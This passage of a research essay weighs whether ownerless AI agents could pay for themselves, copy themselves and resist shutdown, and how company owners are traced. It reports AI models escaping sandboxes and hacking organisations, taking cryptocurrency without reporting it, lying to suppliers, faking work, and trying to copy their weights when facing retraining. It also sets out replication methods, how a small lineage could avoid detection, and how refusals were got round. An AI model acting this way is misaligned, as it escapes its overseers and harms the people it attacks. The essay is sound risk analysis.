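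Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, which wouldn't cover the translation agent's costs. They don't report what the blogging agent spent.

### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, let a model run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. For about a month an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages. People gave it an opening balance. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler and charged an hourly fee for restocking.

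Claudius lost money. It did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. Employees also talked it into giving discounts. When one of them pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

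Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop did better. Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius records of its customers and of each item's cost, and made it check prices and delivery times before replying to requests. Claudius also opened shops in New York and London. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the checking procedure among its most effective changes, but so much changed at once that its effect is hard to separate from that of the better models. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

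The second phase is good evidence that an AI agent can run a small shop at a profit when people help it. Claudius couldn't make payments, so a person checked its purchases. People also stocked the shelves and dealt with its worst mistakes, such as a plan to fix a price now for onions to be delivered later, which a 1958 American law bans. Some metal cubes became easier to sell at a profit after Andon Labs bought a laser-etching machine. Anthropic doesn't say how much it cost to run the models, and that cost is the largest item in the translation agent's budget.

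Claudius did much worse when Anthropic let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* test it. Futurism reports that the agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and soon went broke. The journalists were trying to find its weaknesses, but an agent selling to the public would also meet some customers who do this.

Andon Labs has run other shops too. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Agents made the business decisions and could pay Andon Labs for help with ordering and physical work.

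### A simulated year of business

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation called Vending-Bench. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. The second version added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

In a 2026 test, three models ran competing simulated vending machines and could email each other. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is about $31 per simulated day, including any starting money. The result suggests that newer models can manage money sensibly over a long series of decisions, which Claudius failed to do over a month in 2025, but it doesn't show whether they could find real customers.

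### The Remote Labor Index

The translation agent is more like a freelancer than a shopkeeper, so *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a closer test of its prospects. It consists of 240 projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The professionals reported an average price of $632.60, a median of $200 and a total of $143,991. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if they think a reasonable client would accept its work.

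The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025, and newer models score far higher. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the newest scores, which come from a comparison that Anthropic published in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 about 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 20.8%.

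Whether a given success rate is profitable depends on the cost of each attempt. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If Fable 5 spent the full amount every time, each success would cost about $949, well above the average project price. At Fable 5.2's success rate, each success would cost about $363, which is below the average price but above the median. Actual costs should be lower, because the Center set the limit high enough that most attempts would finish without reaching it. The best models may therefore already be able to do some of this work for less than a human would charge.

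A freelancer also has to know when work is good enough to send. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators, but the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans accepted 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a room instead of rendering it from its own crude 3D model. This counts as one failure in the benchmark, but an agent that sent such work to paying clients would have to give refunds and would lose customers. It would also have no human colleague to catch the problem first.

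### What the tests leave out

*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, for example. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI met the standard the group expects of its employees.

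The tests also provide several things that an ownerless system would have to get for itself. One is start-up money. If setting up the translation agent cost somebody $2,000, its surplus of $5 a day would take 400 days to repay them. Another is a legal identity. Most of the index's projects came from freelancers with verified accounts on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. An agent would need a person or company to open such an account, or would have to find customers elsewhere.

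Agents in the Remote Labor Index also don't have to compete for work. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) cites a third-party count in which translation jobs posted on Upwork fell by 20% in 2025. The article attributes the fall to clients now being able to do many small jobs themselves with ChatGPT or a similar tool. The translation agent would have the same problem, since its customers could go directly to the model it uses.

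SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 Upwork freelancers. After ChatGPT's release, a freelancer's hourly rate became a better predictor of who got hired in the work most exposed to AI, while education, job history and client ratings became less informative. This could help a new agent with no reputation compete on price. But its rivals can buy the same models, so they can also lower their prices when inference gets cheaper, and the agent may be no better off.

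Copying also adds costs. Suppose the translation agent starts a copy of itself that needs its own server and tools, and the two share the same nine customers. They still take in $45 a day, but their costs rise from $40 to $48, so the $5 surplus becomes a $3 loss. A copy pays for itself only if it finds new customers, so an agent that copied itself just to avoid being shut down could go broke.

### Whether a narrow or occasional profit is enough

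Qu and colleagues think self-sovereign agents may be possible even though earning money is difficult, because an agent needs to be profitable only at one narrow kind of work, or only some of the time.

An AI agent could cover its costs even if it found work on only some days. Suppose a translation agent works 100 days a year, makes a surplus of $20 on each, and pays only $3 a day for its server on the other 265. Its working days produce a surplus of $2,000, its idle days cost $795, and it finishes the year $1,205 ahead.

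Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index* also gives some support to the idea of a narrow speciality, because the early successes were concentrated in a few areas, including audio editing, logos and report writing. An agent that accepted only those jobs could have done much better than the overall 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates don't fall as projects take humans longer, and that models finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. Such work could be very profitable while clients still pay for human hours.

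That advantage may not last. If an agent can do a job cheaply, so can a business run by people with the same model, and the price will tend to fall towards the cost of computing. An ownerless agent would have one advantage, because it wouldn't need to make a profit for anybody. But an agent that only covers its costs has no savings for a bad month. An agent with a single source of income, such as the meme coins that funded Spore.fun's agents, can also lose it. A narrow profit is enough to make an agent self-funding, but it gives little reason to expect the agent to last for years unless it can find new work when the old work stops paying.

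### Whether fraud would pay better

Qu and colleagues worry that an agent trying to maximise its revenue could discover that illegal work pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. They note that people already use language models for spam and phishing, and that an agent could keep improving such methods by observing which ones worked. They think training a model to respect the law would make this less likely but not fully prevent it.

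The competitive Vending-Bench test is the closest thing to an experiment on this question. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that the winner, Claude Opus 5, lied to suppliers and broke 11 agreements with its competitors, far more than the other models. But some of those agreements were to fix prices, which is generally illegal for real businesses, and undercutting a price-fixing agreement is competition. Lying to suppliers is closer to fraud. The test doesn't establish that dishonesty caused the win, since GPT-5.6 Sol also broke promises about prices and finished with less money.

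A simulation leaves out some of the problems with real fraud. Platforms close accounts, stablecoin issuers freeze funds, and a fraudster has to keep finding new victims instead of serving the same customers for years, as an honest translator can. Fraud could still be attractive to an agent that needs money quickly or can replace lost accounts cheaply. Honest work could plausibly earn more than fraud over a year, but there is little evidence about which would.

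### What would count as self-support

Agents can now complete a substantial share of selected freelance projects to a standard clients would accept, and can run a small shop at a profit with human help. But neither Project Vend nor the benchmarks show an agent covering all its own costs with revenue from real customers.

A year of audited accounts showing a surplus without human subsidy would be convincing evidence that an AI system can pay for itself. A year is long enough to include slow months, changes in platforms' rules and the replacement of at least one model. The translation agent would have to take in at least $14,600 in that year, and more if somebody expected their start-up money back. The accounts would have to include computing at the normal price, with no free credits from a supplier, and a fair wage for anyone who fixed the software or answered a complaint.

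The auditor would also have to check who the customers were. A programmer who wanted the experiment to succeed could use different wallets to buy eight translations a day, and the subsidy would appear in the accounts as sales.

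## Whether an AI system can copy itself and resist shutdown

An agent that covers its costs still stops if somebody switches off its only server. Copies on other machines would protect it, but they disappear too when hosts delete them, machines fail or rent goes unpaid. An original and all its descendants form a lineage, which grows if new copies start faster than old ones disappear and otherwise eventually dies out.

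### The persistence condition

Suppose each copy starts another every 10 days on average and lasts 20 days on average. A lineage of 1,000 copies then gains about 100 a day and loses about 50, so it doubles in about 14 days. If the copies last only 5 days, the lineage still gains 100 a day but loses 200, and it halves in about 7 days. As a formula:

daily growth rate = 1 ÷ (days between new copies) − 1 ÷ (days a copy lasts)

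Dividing 0.69 by this rate gives the doubling time, or the halving time if the rate is negative. The number of copies grows only if each copy starts more than one other, on average, before it disappears. That average is two in the first case and one half in the second.

The formula assumes that both rates stay the same, so a single large clean-up has only a temporary effect. If hosts deleted 90% of the first lineage in one day and then did nothing more, it would return to its old size in about 46 days. If they instead cut the average life of a copy from 20 days to 9 and kept it there, the lineage would slowly die out.

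A small lineage can die out by chance. Even if copies last 20 days on average, a lineage that starts from one copy has a 50% chance of dying out, because the first few copies may all disappear before replacing themselves. If it starts from ten copies, the chance is about one in a thousand, assuming the copies fail independently. But real copies would run the same software and might share a supplier or wallet, so one bad update or closed account could end many of them together.

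### From separate steps to a working copy

In 2025 researchers were still testing the steps of copying one at a time. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, set AI agents 201 tasks in four areas: acquiring resources, taking a model's weights from the computer that stores them, installing copies on other computers, and staying there. The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the tests, found that the best models consistently did well at obtaining computing resources, for example through cloud companies' ordering systems, but struggled to install themselves there and keep their access. *RepliBench* concluded that no model tested could yet fully replicate itself. The institute warned that a model that passed every separate task might still fail to combine the steps.

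The AI safety group Palisade Research followed with a test of the whole process in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told an agent to break into a second computer and install a working language model there, along with the software that lets the model act. Each target had one deliberate security flaw and no further defences. A run succeeded if the newly installed model answered requests.

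| Model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight | 47 | 9 | 19% |
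| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 48 | 16 | 33% |

The success rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so its success rate is about 15% if refusals count as failures. Air and colleagues found that rewording the request could get around some refusals, and anyone can train an open-weight model to stop refusing.

The Claude models improved mostly at the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.6 gained full control in 35 runs and produced 29 working copies. Opus 4 could already get into a badly protected machine, but it usually couldn't move a very large file and get the model running at the other end.

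The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than copies of themselves. The researchers gave them Qwen's weights because the Claude and GPT weights stay on their makers' computers. The 81% is Opus 4.6's success rate at setting up a different, weaker model. Qwen would then make any further copies, at its own success rate.

The Qwen models did copy themselves. The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of second-generation runs and 6% of third-generation runs. If each lineage had only one attempt at each stage, about one in a thousand would complete all three. A real lineage could try again after a failure, as long as nobody noticed the first attempt.

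In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India. It took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. The researchers ended the experiment while the last copy was working and could have continued. This one successful chain is good evidence that such copying can happen, but it doesn't show how often it would.

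Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out that the researchers told the models to replicate and directed them at systems full of flaws. Air and colleagues add that real servers usually have several layers of protection, and that the targets stored passwords in places where real web applications rarely keep them. They also note that a target needs powerful graphics processors, which few computers on the open internet have. The agents knew the address of each target in advance, and Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle outside a laboratory.

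### A worm that runs on stolen computing

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions used a test network closer to a real office's. They built a worm that uses an open-weight language model to work out how to attack each machine it encounters, and released it 15 times, for seven days each. The isolated network had 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and smaller connected devices, all with common security flaws that the researchers had planted.

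On average, the worm gained a high level of access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or about 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. Small devices can't run a language model, so copies on those devices sent their prompts to copies on machines with graphics processors. Several machines could run the model, so removing one would not stop the rest.

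A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks and stops spreading once people repair the flaws those attacks use. Guan and colleagues found that their worm also exploited three flaws that became public only after its language model's training ended, because it could read the security notices. Repairing one flaw would therefore block one line of attack while the worm looked for others. This makes new infections harder to prevent, but it doesn't help a copy survive on a machine whose owner has found it.

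Going from one machine to about 21 in a week would mean doubling every 1.6 days if growth was steady. But nobody on the test network was looking for the worm or removing copies. Like Palisade's tests, the experiment measured how fast copies start but not how long they last, and persistence depends on both. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding, so defenders might have found it quickly, but a criminal's version would probably be harder to find.

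### Copies on household devices

The machines that can run a good language model are expensive, and somebody normally monitors them. Anthropic has studied whether a line of AI copies could spread without such machines. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, argue that small models may be only months away from being able to spread across cheap connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. They expect the copies to multiply slowly, taking days to double in number, but to be hard to eliminate because there would be no central point to switch off.

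In the first of three main experiments, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. This matters because household devices vary so much that a program written for one often won't run on another.

The second experiment tested whether such devices could run a useful model. In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) reports that the researchers split a version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 500-token reply would take more than 20 minutes. At that speed, an agent that needs hundreds of replies to break into a machine would take days, and it would have to keep all 15 boxes connected throughout.

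In the third experiment, a worm started on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices and had to set up a working model on all the others. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the process. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

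Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Zhou and Freeman also found that small models did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones. According to Nolan, the success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Successive copies might therefore get better at copying themselves without any change to the model's weights.

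Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". The researchers had launched the agents with their own software and instructed them to spread, and the target machines required no password. Kurtzer also thought the experiment did not demonstrate what the title claimed. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from The Register, a technology news site. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, viewed the study more favourably, as a reminder to watch for when models become capable enough.

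The missing password is a fair criticism, but the researchers had already said that it made their result an upper limit on real-world success. The complaint that the worm was told to spread is weaker. A person who released such a worm would also give it that instruction, so an experiment on what a worm can do may reasonably include it.

A more serious limit is that the imitation devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so the model directing the worm ran on a separate server. Disconnecting that server would have stopped the whole lineage, so the experiment didn't produce the lineage the researchers warn about, one with no central point to switch off. Their forecast depends on a small model becoming good enough to direct the worm, and on cheap devices running that model fast enough to be useful. The only evidence on speed comes from the television boxes, and it gives little support to the forecast.

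### The incidents of July 2026

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from accidents at AI companies. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to have no connection to the internet. Without being told to, the models broke out and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test.

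The models were active on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised, and they also broke into other companies. Anthropic then checked its records and found that several Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly closed environments and hacked three organisations, in some cases as early as April. One model had tried to access money without permission and uploaded malicious code to a software repository.

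These incidents are strong evidence that an AI company can fail to notice what its own models are doing, for days in OpenAI's case and apparently for months in Anthropic's. They provide much less evidence that a model can copy itself. The Center for AI Safety describes break-ins and stolen data but no model that installed itself on somebody else's computer. A model can break into a computer while running on its maker's machines, and in that case the maker can end the attack as soon as it finds out.

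In *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, Nolan (2026) describes attacks on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico, and suggests that some agents may still have been active in September. In *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, Townsend (2026) reports that OpenAI agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months, or roughly 170 to 200 a day, while its moderator tried to remove them.

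The wiki's moderator could delete the agents' posts but could not stop the agents. That is a kind of persistence, and it shows how little a victim can do. But the agents didn't have to survive any attempt to remove them. OpenAI was in a very different position, and nothing in these reports suggests that it tried to switch off an agent and failed.

### Whether a system would try

A model that can copy itself may have no tendency to do so. Air and colleagues distinguish ability from tendency and measured only ability. On tendency, they review experiments in which other researchers gave models a reason to copy themselves. Zhang and colleagues (2025) put models under pressure and gave them access to a group of computers, and more than half of the models tried to copy themselves. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that some models tried to copy their weights to another server when they learned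 that they would be replaced.

Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, against 0.5% in a comparison group. The large difference is good evidence that the situation caused the behaviour. However, the behaviour was rare without this training, and the researchers tested an early model in a scenario they had designed.

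According to Air and colleagues, the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though measured success at it rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The July incidents make this somewhat less reassuring. The OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox because doing so helped with a task, though they had no apparent wish to survive or spread. An agent might copy itself for a similar reason if it expected to be interrupted before it finished a task. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which discusses whether models could start unauthorised deployments inside AI companies, quotes METR's finding that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

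An AI system's tendency to copy itself without being told to matters most if the system escapes by accident. Someone who wanted to release a self-sovereign agent could instruct it to make copies, as the researchers did in all three studies.

### Seized machines and rented machines

The copies in these studies ran on computers that they had broken into or that required no login. Copies that spread this way hold no assets, because an infected server still belongs to its owner, who can disconnect it. Guan and colleagues emphasise that stolen computing makes each new infection free for the attacker. An agent that supported itself would instead have to pay for the computers it ran on.

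An AI system that steals money controls it but, like any thief, does not own it. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model had no funds for a coding task, so it spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and did not mention this in its report. Test coins normally have no market value, so the loss was probably trivial.

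The kind of ownerless AI system considered here would rent its machines with money it already controls. A customer who rents a server has full control of it from the start, so the hacking results matter less here than the later steps. The most comparable Palisade runs are those in which the agent had gained full control of the target. Opus 4.6 went on to produce a working copy in 29 of 35 such runs, and Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 28. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reports an earlier experiment in which an open-weight model had direct access to the target from the beginning, and 70% of attempts succeeded.

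Renting a server is therefore technically easier than breaking into one. It doesn't require a security flaw, and nobody has a reason to raise the alarm when a customer installs a language model on a server it has paid for. RepliBench found in 2025 that models were already good at dealing with cloud companies' systems. They were weaker then at installing a model on a server, but have improved a great deal since.

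The difficulty is paying for a new copy until it finds customers. An agent has to save this money first, which sets the time between copies. Air and colleagues put the price of a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. The translation agent, with daily costs of $40 and a surplus of $5, would need 80 days to save ten days' costs for one copy. Its copies would have to last more than 80 days on average for their number to grow. If the price of its language model halved, it could save for a copy in under 13 days. Both savings times assume that every copy finds nine daily customers of its own.

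Copies on rented machines would probably last longer than copies on hacked ones. The owner of a hacked server wants the copy gone as soon as they notice it, while a hosting firm earns money from its customers and may not care what they are. But a copy on a rented machine disappears when it can no longer pay the rent, even if nobody is trying to remove it.

Spore.fun, the only lineage described so far that paid for its computing with money from real buyers, died out without anyone having to track down its agents. Adam and Eve, the first two agents, had three children each on average, but later generations averaged about 0.7, then 0.25, then none, because the agents couldn't sell enough of their coins.

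A lineage could also combine the two methods by starting on stolen machines and using them to earn money to rent others. ROME's unauthorised cryptocurrency mining is a small example of the first step. The combination would avoid the need for start-up funds, but it would give investigators of the theft a reason to trace the money to the rented machines.

### Whether a large lineage is easier to stop

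METR set out its rogue replication threat model in 2024. In Air and colleagues' summary of the model, autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown are a distinct class of threat. The number of copies is as much a concern as any single agent. Once copies are running in many places, Air and colleagues write, there is "no single off switch", and somebody has to disable every copy.

A common-sense reply is that a larger lineage is also easier to find and to cut off from money and machines. At Palisade's prices, renting a machine for each of 10,000 copies would cost between $240,000 and $480,000 a day, or roughly $88 million to $175 million a year. The lineage would have to get at least that much from customers or victims. Spending on that scale would be noticeable to hosting firms, and raising the money by fraud would lead to a very large number of complaints. If hosts learned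 to recognise the lineage's software, they could quickly close many of its accounts.

Large models are also harder to hide because of the equipment they need. Nolan notes that the most capable ones have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. A rogue copy would need the same kind of equipment, which relatively few companies rent out. Even the medium-sized Qwen3.5-122B has weights of about 119 gigabytes, so copying and running it involves a large transfer followed by heavy use of graphics processors.

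Air and colleagues agree that these signals make detection possible, but doubt that it would work well in practice. AI companies and their customers move large models around every day, so a rogue transfer looks like normal activity. The copies in their tests also used several transfer methods and set themselves up differently each time, so there is no single pattern to search for. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant found that organisations typically took 10 days to detect an intrusion.

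That comparison exaggerates the lineage's advantage because it leaves out the time needed to find the next target. If a copy lasts 10 days before somebody removes it, the lineage grows only if each copy finds and takes over another suitable machine within that time. Palisade supplied the targets, so its tests don't show how long the search would take. Finding servers with powerful graphics processors and weak security could take a long time. Household devices are far more numerous, and most are unmonitored, but they are the least able to run a capable model.

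A lineage can also keep spreading after it is found. Guan and colleagues recall that the WannaCry worm of 2017 locked the files of hundreds of thousands of computers within days. A patch for the flaw it used had been available for months, but many owners hadn't installed it. The attack was obvious, but that did little to limit it because the people who noticed it weren't the people who could protect each machine. This example applies to seized machines. If the machines were rented, a few hundred hosting firms could probably do more in a week than millions of careless owners could in a year, provided that the firms could tell which customers to disconnect.

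AI companies have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's policy originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. A 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version removed it from those triggers. OpenAI moved it from the risks it tracks to a category for further research, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model. Both changes are hard to reconcile with the test results, which improved sharply over the same period. They would make more sense if the companies thought a lineage could copy itself but not survive for long, though there is still very little evidence for or against that view.

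The argument from size is strongest against a lineage large enough to do national-scale damage, especially one that rents its machines, but much weaker against a small one. Twenty copies on rented machines would cost $480 to $960 a day, about as much as a small business spends on staff. They would produce no unusual traffic and no wave of complaints if they did honest work. As long as they earned enough to cover that cost and each one replaced itself slightly more than once, they could continue for years without anyone having a reason to look for them.

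## How investigators trace the people behind a company

Police, tax offices, banks and journalists often have to find the person behind a company. Their methods can work well when that person has left traces, but they depend on there being a person to find. If investigators had a reason to look into a self-propagating AI system, such as an unpaid tax bill, they would probably start with the company that rents the servers.

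### How an owner hides

Owners usually hide by putting several legal entities between themselves and the asset. One company owns the asset, another company owns the first, and each is in a different country, so an investigator has to get records from one government after another. Nominee directors sign the documents. A trust at the top makes the search even harder, because it has no shareholders and the document that names its beneficiaries is usually private.

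Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine's president until 2014, lived on a large estate outside Kyiv called Mezhyhirya but said he owned only a small part of it. The Ukrainian journalist Serhiy Leshchenko and others used company registers to trace who held the rest:

1. Tantalit, a Ukrainian company, held the estate.
2. Euro East Beteiligungs, an Austrian company, owned almost all of Tantalit.
3. Blythe (Europe), a British company, owned part of Euro East.
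4. P&A Corporate Services Trust, in Liechtenstein, owned Blythe.

Yanukovych's name did not appear at any level. After he fled in February 2014, divers recovered about 200 folders of papers that somebody had thrown into the estate's reservoir. They included receipts and contracts for work on the estate, which showed whom the companies served. The registers had shown only how the companies were connected.

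Someone could build the same four layers around the translation agent. An investigator who got no further than Liechtenstein couldn't tell whether the programmer was hiding behind the trust or nobody was giving instructions any more.

### The order of search

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering. Its Recommendation 24 covers companies. According to FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023), countries must ensure that authorities can get adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on a company's true owners from a public register or an equally efficient alternative. FATF found in its reviews that countries prevented misuse better when they combined several sources, such as a register and the company's own records.

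The order in which to look for an owner comes from Recommendation 10, on the checks that banks make. Andres Knobel leads research on beneficial ownership at the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy. Knobel (2026), in *Beneficial Ownership of Bank Accounts & Exchange of Information*, summarises the order as follows:

1. The bank looks for anyone with 25% of the shares.
2. If it finds nobody, or doubts the answer, it looks for anyone who controls the company by other means.
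3. If it still finds nobody or has doubts, it identifies the senior manager.

The results for the translation agent's company depend on what the programmer has done.

| Step | Programmer owns the company openly | Nominee holds the shares for the programmer | Programmer has left and the software decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Share of 25% | The programmer | The nominee, wrongly | Nobody |
| 2. Control by other means | Not needed | The programmer, if the bank looks further | Nobody, unless someone can overrule the software |
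| 3. Senior manager | Not needed | Probably the nominee | Nobody, unless the company employs a human manager |

A nominee with convincing papers can end the search at the first step, because the bank continues only if it has doubts. The last column shows a different kind of failure, because every step is meant to identify a living person, and a company with no members and no human manager may not have one.

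The second step can still identify a programmer who has left the company only on paper. The European Union's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation defines control as the ability to exercise significant influence and "impose relevant decisions". The definition covers decisions that move the company's assets, and it also covers informal arrangements with nominees. A programmer who kept a copy of the wallet's key, or the ability to install new software, would probably meet it.

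### The United States

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to give law enforcement a national register of company owners. The original reporting rule took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* by Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz. In March 2025 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) exempted every domestic company. The roughly 20,000 foreign companies still covered don't have to name owners who are "US persons".

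FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) says FinCEN will also delete the information Americans had already reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the reporting as a burden on millions of law-abiding business owners.

On 27 October 2026, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that domestic companies remain exempt while the case continues, and that it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting records. *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership reporting rules* (Singh, 2026) reports the states' claim that the exemption covers more than 99.9% of the companies Congress meant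 to include, which is consistent with the fall from 32 million to 20,000. The Supreme Court has declined to hear two challenges to the Act itself (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*), so the Act remains law, though hardly any company has to comply with it.

American LLCs, including those run by software, no longer have to tell FinCEN who owns them. This exemption covers Aineko LLC, the Ohio company that Manfred reportedly formed. State law does little to fill the gap. New York's LLC Transparency Act took effect in January 2026, but according to Troutman Pepper Locke, its disclosure duties apply to foreign LLCs that register to do business there.

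Banks must still ask who owns a company when the company opens an account. Bisanz and colleagues note that FinCEN is legally required to revise this rule too, although FinCEN calls the check an important control. A company that keeps all its money in its own cryptocurrency wallet may never have to answer the question.

### The European Union

European rules are becoming stricter about what companies must report, but the public can see less of that information. Transparency International EU's *European Union’s regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) describes the changes. In 2015 the EU required member states to set up registers of beneficial owners, which people could search only if they had a "legitimate interest". A 2018 law opened the registers to everyone, but in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that unrestricted access as a violation of privacy.

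The Court of Justice of the European Union went further on 3 September 2026 in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026). The case concerned a Latvian law that put the personal details of all shareholders in public limited companies online, where anyone could download them in bulk. The court held that EU law forbids such unconditional access. Police and banks can still get the information, but journalists doing work like Leshchenko's may first have to prove a legitimate interest.

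From 10 July 2027 the new regulation will apply the same definition of a beneficial owner across the EU. A beneficial owner is anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or controls it, and companies must always check for both, not just look for control when nobody meets the 25% threshold. The definition can cover people who hold less than 25% through a chain of companies. Someone who owns 60% of a company that owns 40% of another has an indirect stake of only 24% in the second, but still counts as its beneficial owner because they control the first.

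Baker McKenzie's *European Union new UBO rules come into force* (2026) reports that companies must disclose nominee arrangements, including who instructs the nominee. Penalties can include fines, removal from the register and a ban on paying dividends, though a dividend ban would have little effect on an AI agent that keeps its profits.

The regulation also applies to some companies from outside the EU. If the translation agent's LLC wanted an account at a German bank, it would have to register its owners in Germany, even though it didn't have to in the United States. It would also have to register them if it bought a building in the EU, but normally not if it only rented a server there.

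A company that can't identify a beneficial owner may file a statement that "there is no beneficial owner", with an explanation. It must then name its senior managers, whom the regulation defines as natural persons, so the filing must still identify a human. A foundation has even less room to report having no owner, because the regulation always counts its founders as beneficial owners, whether or not they kept any control.

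### How often the search fails

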